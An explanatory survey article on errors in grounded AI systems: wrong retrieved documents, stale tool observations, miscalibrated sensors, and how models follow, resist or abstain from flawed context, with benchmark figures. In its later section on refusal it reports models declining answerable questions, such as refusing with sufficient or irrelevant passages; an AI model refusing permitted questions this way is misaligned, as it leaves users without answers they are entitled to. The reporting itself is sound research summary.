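# Errors introduced by grounding: wrong documents, stale tool state and miscalibrated sensors

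## What grounding is, and the points at which an outside source can fail

Grounding an AI model means making its output depend on an outside source that the system consults at the time of use. The source may be a collection of documents, a software tool such as a database query, or a sensor such as a camera or a scale. Companies that sell access to language models offer grounding mainly as a remedy for invented answers. Google Cloud defines it as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information", and lets customers connect its models to web search, map data or their own files. The company promises that grounding will reduce invented facts and provide links that let readers check where an answer came from.

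The word "grounding" has an older use in philosophy, for the problem of how symbols come to have meaning. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that solving that problem would not solve the engineering one. A language model's words may well refer to the world even when the system around it cannot find and repair new errors as they occur.

Without an outside source, a model works from memory. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this knowledge "parametric" and answering from it alone "closed-book". It does not cover anything after the training data ends, or anything the training text never contained, such as a company's private files. When the model knows little about a subject, it may still produce a fluent, specific and false answer, known as a hallucination. Lewis, Perez and colleagues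 (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, added that such a model cannot easily revise its memory, and that nobody can readily inspect what an answer is based on.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the remedy Lewis and colleagues proposed, has become the standard way of grounding answers in text. The system searches a document collection for passages related to the question and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. Lewis and colleagues used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, and showed that replacing the collection changed the facts the model could draw on without retraining it. Tools extend the idea beyond text collections. A tool result is whatever a file read, database query, web call or program returns to the model, and an agent is a model that calls tools over many steps to carry out a task. *The FACTS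 Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, separately scores answers given from memory, with a search tool and from a supplied document, because each draws on different abilities.

We can compare them using an invented example. At 14:00 a worker in the east room of a warehouse asks a system, "Is there a box left on shelf 4?" Boxes weigh 2 kg each. The shelf held one box that morning, and a colleague took it at 11:00, so the correct answer is no. A model working from memory has no information about the shelf, because no training text described it. It may decline to answer. Otherwise it will guess, giving a reply that sounds plausible for a warehouse, perhaps "Yes, there is one box left". The obvious improvement is to connect the model to a source whose information comes from the shelf itself.

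### The chain from the world to the answer

A grounded answer depends on five steps.

1. The referent is the thing in the world that the answer is about: here, shelf 4 in the east room and whatever stands on it.
2. The capture is a record or sensor reading that turns the state of the referent into data, such as a line in a stock table or a weight in kilograms.
3. The channel is the software that selects one capture among many and delivers it, for instance a search engine or a database query.
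4. The context is all the input the model receives for a given output: instructions, the question, retrieved passages, the results of earlier tool calls.
5. The output is an answer in words or, for an agent or a robot, an action.

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) write an agent's context before step t as the sequence (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where p is the prompt, each a is an action such as reading a file, and each o is the observation that came back. Each observation is a snapshot that stays unchanged in the context while the file or shelf it describes goes on changing.

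Errors pass easily down this chain. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) explained that when one component of a computer system delivers a wrong result, its failure becomes a fault in the next component's input. *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (2026) describes a similar five-stage chain, from evidence to action, and adds that the stages can repeat. When an agent searches twice, the first result shapes the second query, so an early error also affects which evidence is available to a later check.

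Miscalibration happens at capture. Calibration here means how closely a sensor's readings match the true quantities. (Research on language models also uses the word for how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.) Suppose a scale under shelf 4 reads 2 kg too high and the shelf is empty. The scale reads 2.0 kg, the weight of one box, so the model answers that one box is left. Every step after capture worked. The channel delivered the right sensor's reading, which was only seconds old, and the model's arithmetic was correct.

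A wrong document is a retrieved passage that does not contain the answer to the question asked, or that answers a different question. The error arises when the channel selects what to return. For example, the warehouse's west room also has a shelf 4, and a search for "shelf 4" returns that room's record, "Shelf 4: 1 box". The record is accurate and current for the west room, but the model uses it to answer a question about the other shelf 4 and again says yes.

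An observation can become stale in the time between capture and use, rather than at any one step. Say the agent queried the stock table at 08:00 for another job and received "Shelf 4: 1 box" from that morning's count. The table changed to zero when the colleague took the box at 11:00 and scanned it out, but at 14:00 the context still holds the earlier result. In Liu and colleagues' notation, an observation oᵢ of a resource R is stale at step j if it remains in the context and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R), where readⱼ(R) is what a fresh read at step j would return.

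The table itself can also be out of date. If the colleague forgets to scan the box, even a fresh query returns one box, and only a new count would correct the table. *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations* (Wand and Wang, 1994) lists failure to record real-world changes among the typical causes of wrong data, along with typing errors.

Repeating the read is a quick way to tell these faults apart. A second query to the updated stock table returns zero, which corrects the stale answer. A second search with the same words will probably return the west room's record again, because the query does not name the room. The scale will read 2.0 kg every time, and averaging a hundred readings won't help because they all contain the same error, so someone has to correct the sensor.

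### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if it matches the source in the model's context, and true if it matches the world. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave an exact test for faithfulness, which they called attribution. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s", where s is interpreted relative to a given time. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether s is a fact, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

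The three grounded answers about the shelf all pass the test. "According to the record, there is one box on shelf 4" is true of the west room's record because the entry does not name a room. It is true of the morning count because the entry does not give a time. It is also true of the scale's reading after one division, since the test allows simple arithmetic on the source.

| Source of the answer | What the context contains | Answer | Faithful | True |
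|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Only the question | Yes, one box | No source to match | No |
| West room's record | "Shelf 4: 1 box" | Yes, one box | Yes | No |
| This morning's stock count | "Shelf 4: 1 box" | Yes, one box | Yes | No |
| Scale that reads 2 kg too high | "Shelf 4: 2.0 kg; one box weighs 2 kg" | Yes, one box | Yes | No |

Automated checks of grounded systems mostly measure faithfulness. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering on company documents, includes a typical one. A second model breaks the answer into separate claims, looks for each claim in the retrieved passages, and computes

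score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) / total claims.

The answer drawn from the west room's record contains one claim, and the record supports it, so the score is 1/1, the maximum. *WinSyn* explicitly tells the checking model that the score does not measure factual correctness. Such a check compares the output (step five of the chain) with the context (step four). An error from a fault in capture or selection, or from a value that went out of date on the way, is already in the context by then, so the output repeats it and the two agree. The check does catch a different fault that is also worth catching, where the model misreads or embellishes its source.

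The warehouse example is invented, but published papers describe the same pattern. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on extracting figures from electronics datasheets, reports that a model copied a table row word for word from a motor driver's datasheet to support a claim about another part's operating temperature. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that pays the wrong person because a phone number in its notes now belongs to someone else. They say this is neither a hallucination nor a retrieval error, since the note matches what the agent once observed.

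A grounding check can overlook the date of a source. Microsoft's commercial tool *Groundedness detection* can rewrite an answer as well as flag it. In one of Microsoft's own examples, the question is "What is the current interest rate?", the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The tool changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", dropping the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction has replaced a true answer with a false one. Rashkin and colleagues' test allows an objection to this correction, because it ties each sentence to a time, and a source dated July 2024 supports only a claim about July 2024. Microsoft tells developers to keep their sources accurate and current, which is sound advice, but the tool doesn't check whether they have done so.

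An answer can also be true without being faithful. If the model disregarded the west room's record and answered "No", it would be right about the shelf, but a faithfulness check would mark the claim as unsupported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) warns that when the context is wrong, its own checker may flag correct statements as baseless and miss false ones that the context supports. A milder mismatch occurs when a model reports that its evidence is missing although the question had an answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, counts such a reply as possibly faithful but incorrect.

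Which property matters more depends on what the user wants. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and forbids any use of outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document. That rule is right for summarising a contract, since the reader wants to know what the contract contains, including its mistakes. But the worker in the east room needs the stock table only to find out about the shelf, so a model that gives a false answer by following the table faithfully has not helped.

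### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a failure of an outside source loud when the tool returns an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool is unavailable, and quiet when the call succeeds and returns a well-formed value that is wrong. One of his examples of a quiet failure is a cache, a store of earlier results, that returns an old value in the correct format. Avižienis and colleagues had made the same distinction two decades earlier, between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures. But they use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all, whereas recent papers on AI agents, including Kraishan's, often use "silent" for a wrong value returned without an error message.

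Each source in the warehouse can fail in a way the model can detect. The search may find no record, the database may time out, or the scale's cable may come loose, causing the software to return an error code. The context then contains a sign that information is missing, and the model can try again, use another source or tell the worker that it does not know. The three failures described earlier leave no such sign.

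Whether an error goes unnoticed can depend on its size. Wand and Wang distinguish data that correspond to no possible state of the world from data that correspond to a possible but incorrect one. A stock count of −3 boxes is impossible, and a simple rule in the software can turn it into an error message. A count of one box is possible, and the scale's error goes unnoticed only because 2 kg happens to equal the weight of a box. If the scale had read 0.7 kg too high, it would have shown 0.7 kg for the empty shelf, which matches no whole number of boxes, and a similar rule could have flagged it.

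In the invented case, the context behind each false answer is identical, character for character, to one that a true answer could have had, so reasoning over that context alone could not expose the error. Real contexts often include more information, such as a date, the name of a building, or a second value that disagrees with the first, and a model that attends to these may catch the error. Where no such clue exists, the correction has to come from outside the context, and Reynolds adds that it must come by a route sufficiently independent of the one that failed. Weighing the empty shelf again on the same scale does not meet that condition, but testing the scale with a standard weight does, because the scale shows 7 kg when a 5 kg weight is on the shelf.

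## How retrieval returns the wrong document

A document collection can hold millions of passages, but a model's prompt has room for only a few, so retrieval software has to choose among them without knowing the answer. It does this by measuring how closely each passage resembles the question, but a close match can still be about the wrong room, company or year.

### From the question to a handful of passages

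To study these errors, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a question-answering system with a design common in industry (*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, 2025). Such a system goes through five steps before the model writes anything.

1. Splitting: software cuts each document into passages, called chunks, often a few hundred words long.
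2. Embedding: a neural network turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps one to three thousand numbers. Training has taught the network to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The question gets a vector too.
3. Ranking: the system compares the question's vector with every chunk's vector and sorts the chunks by similarity.
4. Reranking: a slower model reads the question together with each of the leading candidates and sorts them again.
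5. Cut-off: the top k chunks, often five or ten, go into the prompt, and the model never receives the rest.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose someone asks the warehouse's system, "How many boxes did the east room ship in 2025?" To keep the arithmetic short, let each vector have three numbers, for how strongly a text concerns shipments, the east room and the year 2025. (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.) The question's vector is (2, 2, 1). The 2024 annual report contains the sentence "The east room shipped 900 boxes in 2024", with vector (2, 2, 0). The 2025 report contains the sentence "In 2025 it shipped 1,200 boxes" under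 the heading "East room", but the splitter left the heading in the previous chunk, so the sentence's vector is (2, 0, 1).

| Passage | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 report: 900 boxes | (4 + 4 + 0) / (3 × 2.83) | 0.94 |
| 2025 report: 1,200 boxes | (4 + 0 + 1) / (3 × 2.24) | 0.75 |

If the system keeps only one passage, the model receives the wrong year's figure. Cosine similarity adds up agreement across the whole vector, so a mismatch on the year lowers the score a little but can't rule out a passage that matches on everything else.

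### Where the wrong passage gets through

The missing heading in this example is a common problem. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured how often splitting a real 780-page financial report separated figures from the headers that give their meaning. It found that 18.0% of chunks lost their units, such as thousands or millions. A splitter designed to handle tables cut that to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the chunks with numbers still had no fiscal year. The same problem occurs in prose. When Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, it missed the passage with the answer because that chunk said "the country" and never named the Philippines.

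Splitting a document into chunks can also separate a statement from its condition. If a safety manual reads "Shelf 4 holds up to 400 kg. This applies only while the floor bolts are in place", and the split falls between the sentences, a search for the shelf's limit may well return only the first. The result omits the condition even though it comes from the right document and quotes it accurately.

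Collections full of near-duplicates cause retrieval errors even when the documents are split well. American companies file annual reports on a fixed template and reuse much of the wording from year to year. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yousuf, Xu et al., 2026) compared chunks from 25 such filings by five technology companies. Two chunks from the same company and year were on average only 0.054 closer in cosine similarity than two chunks from different filings, which gives a search little basis for telling the filings apart. The problem can be worse with contracts. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that over 95% of the chunks a standard system retrieved from a pool of 362 contracts came from the wrong document.

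Sometimes retrieval returns a passage that shares the question's words but lacks the information it asks for. Leung and colleagues asked what sentences a court gave to two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. The search returned passages about both cases, but none included Nelson's sentence, and the system answered only for Cooper.

Sometimes none of the retrieved passages are relevant. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the system delivers the five highest-ranked passages however poorly they match, without signaling that the search failed. When asked which exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, Leung and colleagues' system retrieved irrelevant passages that mentioned New York and answered with the New York Stock Exchange, although the collection did not contain the answer.

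Their taxonomy sorts errors like these into sixteen types by the stage that causes them.

| Stage | Error types |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Chunks too small; chunks too large; a cut that separates a statement from its context |
| Retrieval | Relevant chunks missed; chunks only loosely related; keywords matched but not the intent |
| Reranking | A relevant chunk placed too low to survive the cut-off; an irrelevant chunk placed high |
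| Generation | Answering instead of declining; fabrication; relying on memory; leaving out details; misinterpreting the text; answering beside the question; confusing the order of events; getting numbers wrong |

Several types of error often occur together, since a bad split leads to a bad search. Leung and colleagues leave out faults in the documents themselves. They also have no separate type for retrieving a passage about the wrong company or year, although that may be the most common error in collections of near-duplicate documents.

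### How much one vector can hold

A better embedding model would separate some of these passages, but researchers disagree about how much better models can help. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in a vector limits which sets of k documents any question can return as the top k results.

In two dimensions, every text is a direction on a circle, and the two documents nearest to a question are always neighbours. If documents A, B, C and D are placed in that order around the circle, no question can have A and C, or B and D, as its top two results, though the other four pairs are possible. Real vectors have far more dimensions, but real collections also have vastly more combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues built a test of this problem, called LIMIT, from very simple queries, and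 leading embedding models failed it.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), a later analysis of the same retrieval model, gives a more encouraging result, that the best achievable quality needs a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the data size. Going from a million documents to a billion would then require about 50% more dimensions. But a proof that good vectors exist does not guarantee that training will find them, so the result is compatible with the failures on LIMIT.

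A retriever can instead store several vectors per text, such as one for each token. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that the gap between what single-vector and multi-vector models can rank is exponential. On their benchmark, ANDOR, extra training barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones.

Traditional keyword search can also return the wrong documents. It does far better than embeddings on the original LIMIT, but *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) added simple near-misses to the collection, and every method got worse. Keyword search then placed only 21% of the relevant documents in its first two results.

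### Chatbots and the day's news

Nobody controls the collection of documents on the open web, and the newest facts may appear on only a few pages. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for fourteen days in February 2026. Each day they collected the leading articles from six regional services of BBC News and had a language model write 25 five-option questions per service. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or a speaker's words, and the wrong options included near misses. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. Without search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

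| Chatbot | All services (%) | US and Canada, in English (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
| Average | 88.1 | 91.3 | 79.3 |

Average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was between 88.9% and 90.0%, so Hindi was the exception. The multiple-choice format also inflates the chatbots' scores. In a one-day check without answer options, average accuracy dropped from 86.9% to about 71%.

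Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. The largest, at 38.8%, was retrieval failure, where the search returned nothing sufficiently relevant. Another 32.7% were what Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence, where the chatbot answered from a source that was on the right topic but reported different details. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate, since all three models agreed on just over half of the errors.

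Much of the chatbots' trouble with Hindi questions comes from retrieving sources that differ from the ones the questions were based on. A BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A chatbot asked about this in Hindi found English-language maritime sources that gave 10–12%, for a different scope and time, and answered with their figure. Across all the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, which may account for some of this by tilting the results towards English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more local stories, which chatbots handle poorly in every language.

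The scoring also deserves some caution because it compares each answer with the BBC article. One article said that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 looked up the figures for each season, calculated 4.95 million, chose "five million" and was marked wrong, though its answer may be closer to the truth. The 32.7% therefore probably includes some correct answers that disagree with the article.

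### Not found, not opened, misread

When a search system gives a wrong answer, the search may never have returned the right page, the model may not have opened the page when it appeared in the results, or the model may have opened it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Suzgun and colleagues could not fully separate these causes because commercial chatbots do not show everything their searches return. Researchers can separate them if they control the document collection and keep the logs.

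*Question's Gambit* (2026) traced 79 wrong answers that GPT-5.5 gave as a search agent. Its searches failed to return a page with the evidence in only three cases. In 53, the page was in the results but the agent never opened or cited it, and in the other 23 the agent used the page and still answered wrongly. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found a similar pattern in long search tasks, where 22.8% of failures occurred because no search had retrieved the evidence. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved. Agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake.

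These figures seem to contradict the news study, in which retrieval accounted for over 70% of errors. Definitions explain part of the difference. When an agent ignores the right page and answers from a neighbouring one, the logs show a selection error, but the news study would probably count it as source divergence. The collection being searched also matters. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on several collections. On a varied set of 100,000 web pages, the search never returned the right page for 43–47% of questions. On two collections of Wikipedia articles, the main problem was that the agent opened a right page and still got the answer wrong. This happened on 48–60% of questions, though the scoring there required an exact match.

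When documents are long, a system can find the right one but miss the page or chunk that answers the question. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) therefore separates finding the filing, the page and the chunk. Yousuf and colleagues report a stark case in which one embedding model put a chunk of the right filing in its first five results for 93% of general questions, but a chunk that supported the answer for only 27%.

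People fail differently from AI systems. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), humans and 17 AI systems used the same keyword search tool. The humans missed the right document on 2.2% of questions and misread the right page on 9.4%. Of all the errors in that comparison, 35.7% came from never finding the right document.

### Repairs and their limits

Most fixes either improve the ranking or give it more input. The table shows measured gains, but the percentages in different rows can't be compared because they measure different things.

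| Repair | What the percentage counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining keyword and vector search | Right document in the first five (Akarsu and colleagues) | 64.4% (keyword alone) | 69.5% |
| Adding a reranker to the combined search | Same | 69.5% | 81.6% |
| Adding company, year and section to each chunk's vector | Supporting chunk in the first five, general questions (Yousuf and colleagues) | 33% | 63% |
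| Letting an agent filter by field and date | Correct answers on multi-step Wikipedia questions (Wang and colleagues) | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Searching repeatedly and opening chosen pages | Correct answers on hard web questions (Wang and colleagues) | 2.2% | 34.7% |

The first two rows come from Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, who compared ten methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. Keyword search beat vector search, at 64.4% against 58.7%, probably because company names and reporting periods appear verbatim in both question and document. To combine the two, the system gives each document the score

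score(d) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank).

The formula favours documents on which the methods agree. A document that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307).

The reranker brought the largest gain in that comparison. Because it reads the question and passage together, it can compare "2025" in one with "2024" in the other. But it can't promote a document missing from its candidates, and for 18.4% of questions the right document was still not in the top five. Akarsu and colleagues also examined 100 failures of the combined search without reranking. In 73 of them, the answer was in a table, where terms such as "net income" and "2019" sit in separate cells and match a question poorly.

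Rewriting the question helped little in the tests, and one method made retrieval worse. In that method, a language model invents a plausible answer, and the system searches for passages that resemble it. This lowered vector search's score from 58.7% to 54.4% because the invented figures led the search towards the wrong documents.

Adding metadata (labels such as company, room or year) fixes the error in the worked example. With "East room, 2025" attached, the right passage has the vector (2, 2, 1) and a cosine of 1.00, ahead of the 2024 passage at 0.94. In the filings Yousuf and colleagues tested, labels nearly tripled the gap between same-filing and different-filing chunks, from 0.054 to 0.152. However, the test had only 120 questions, and for more than a third of the general ones, the first five results still included no supporting chunk.

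Dadopoulos (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, also found that attaching labels to chunks brought the largest gains and that a good reranker was essential for precision. When Akarsu and colleagues added a summary of such details to each document, their combined search improved by only 2.2 points. A likely reason is that they indexed whole documents, which had not lost context by being split into chunks.

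A filter is stricter than a label because it excludes every page that fails a condition, such as a date range. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents wrote these conditions, and accuracy rose with every ranking method on every collection. But 37–54% of the filtered searches matched nothing, and the system fell back on looser matching. Filters also depend on accurate labels, so a wrong date on a page can cause the filter to remove the right answer without any warning.

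Repeated search shows the largest gain, from 2.2% to 34.7%, but searching again explains only part of it. An agent that searched repeatedly and received every result in full reached 13.6%. The rest of the gain came when the agent read short previews and chose which pages to open.

More searching doesn't always reach new material. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for papers that could inspire new research, about half of the right papers never appeared in any search results. The first query returned about two-thirds of the right papers that agents did see, and the agents then left many of those out of their final lists.

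In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), giving agents more results per search brought up more of the right documents, but the rate at which agents opened them and the accuracy of their answers hardly changed. Accuracy improved when the experimenters put the decisive passage directly into the conversation. Even then, one of the two agents sometimes used up its remaining searches without returning an answer.

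## What a wrong document does to the answer, and when a model should resist it

When a prompt contains a wrong passage, a model can repeat it, answer from memory, or decline to answer. To test this, researchers usually plant a false statement about something the model may already know, then check whether the answer matches the statement or the model's earlier answer. Early experiments of this kind seemed to contradict each other.

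### Why two experiments found opposite behaviour

In 2021 Longpre and colleagues took passages containing a correct answer and swapped in a wrong name. Models kept to what they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports both figures and attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were. If someone changes "London" to "Oslo" in a passage about the British Museum, the passage may still mention the Thames, and that mismatch can reveal the change. A passage written around the false answer has no such mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it, and the two sets of models were also three years apart.

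The paper's wider argument is that researchers had been comparing results from three different situations, which it calls regimes.

| Regime | What the model receives | What mainly decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single source | A document and a question | How coherent and assertive the document is |
| 2. Competition | A document that contradicts an answer the model has already given | How well the model knows the fact |
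| 3. Task instruction | A document and an instruction about which source to use | The instruction |

Both older experiments belong to Regime 1, so the difference between their results must come from coherence. Differences in regime explain why the same model can accept a document in one experiment and resist it in another.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about films, books, people and similar subjects, and grouped them by how many views each subject's Wikipedia page gets. A program picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director, and put it in a flat statement of the form "The director of X is Y". In Regime 1, the model received this statement followed by the question. In Regime 2, it answered the question first, then received a message that said a new source disagreed and gave the false statement. A smaller test varied the instruction, using 100 of the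 questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False statement alone (%) | After giving its own answer (%) | Same, little-known subjects (%) | Same, well-known subjects (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
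| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Most of the models resisted the false statement more when they had already answered the question, especially on well-known subjects. Some of this may be due to the message about a disagreeing source, which alerted the model to a conflict. When the experimenter instead put "You said" and the model's earlier answer in the same message as the false statement, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time.

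The instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer practically every time when they were told to use only the document. Claude and GPT-5.5 rarely gave it when they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. So these two models can often resist a false statement, but by default they treat a lone document as the source they should use.

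A model is often right to follow the document, even when the task isn't to summarise it. For example, a document about last week's election should override what the model learned before the election. Resisting the document would not always have helped in this experiment either. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so many of the answers they dropped in favour of the document's were also wrong.

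Longer documents can have a weaker effect than these one-line statements. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025, *HealthContradict*) gave models yes-or-no health questions with documents averaging about 2,300 words, and told them to answer from the document. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, was right 77.5% of the time from memory and 97.5% with a document that supported the correct answer. With a document that supported the wrong answer, it was still right 64.5% of the time, so it usually went against both the document and the instruction.

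### Passages that lack the answer

More often, a wrong document is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the context for a question as sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

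The definition of sufficiency doesn't require the answer to be true, so a passage that gives a definite but false answer counts as sufficient. A check for sufficiency can therefore catch missing information but not false information.

Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 did well when the context was sufficient, but when it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Adding retrieved passages also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop was desirable, because these figures include questions the passages answered.

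Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes a passage supplied the one missing detail. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model to decide when to withhold an answer, using the sufficiency label and the main model's self-rated confidence. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2–10%.

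Newer models still have this problem. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding items. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned things that the wiki documented only later. One asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, when the searchable pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B declared that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. (The answer is 4.)

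Thakur and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the information. On average, models did so for 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with a single search. Joren and colleagues counted all questions, not only those that the model should have declined, so their 2024 experiment measured something different, even though the new result seems to reverse theirs.

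Letting the models search up to two more times lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and hardly changed accuracy on the answerable questions (68.5% to 69.3%). For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The prompt for further searches may also have contributed, since it had the models judge whether the passages were sufficient to answer, not whether they should answer at all.

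Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. Their strict scoring did not count a response as an abstention if the model denied that the item existed, as several recent models often did. Counting these denials as abstentions changes the release-date result.

Models are less likely to abstain when a passage comes close to the answer without giving it. *CLADE* (2026) compared passages that gave no hint of the answer with passages that named only its broader category, such as a family of diseases when the question asked for a specific disease. Naming the broader category made three small models abstain 13.8 percentage points less often.

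Agents may give fewer wrong answers when their search can return nothing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from three document collections and compared two search methods. With a standard mix of keyword and vector search, which tends to return something related whatever the query, agents refused 76.7% of questions and answered 12.8% wrongly. When agents instead wrote explicit conditions that a passage had to meet, they refused 82.8% and answered 8.3% wrongly, probably because repeated empty results are a clearer sign that the answer is missing.

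### Models that ignore or refuse a correct document

Models can fail even when they are given the right document, so making them more sceptical would solve only part of the problem.

Some models decline to answer even when the passages are sufficient. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 25.9% of the questions and GPT-5 on 6.5%. Claude was also among the best at declining when it should, so part of its success came from general caution. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o almost never missed a flaw in a single document but refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered.

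Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained this way. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

A strict instruction can also make a model withhold an answer it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer only from three passages, all accurate but irrelevant to the question. It abstained all 147 times, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. For example, when asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given irrelevant ones.

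Small models often fail to use the passages they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers that models of up to 7 billion parameters gave with the right passage in the prompt. Most of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In the health test by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with a correct document (70.0%) than from memory (77.9%). A version trained further on biomedical text scored higher with the document (91.1%) than from memory (82.4%), so training can fix at least some of the problem.

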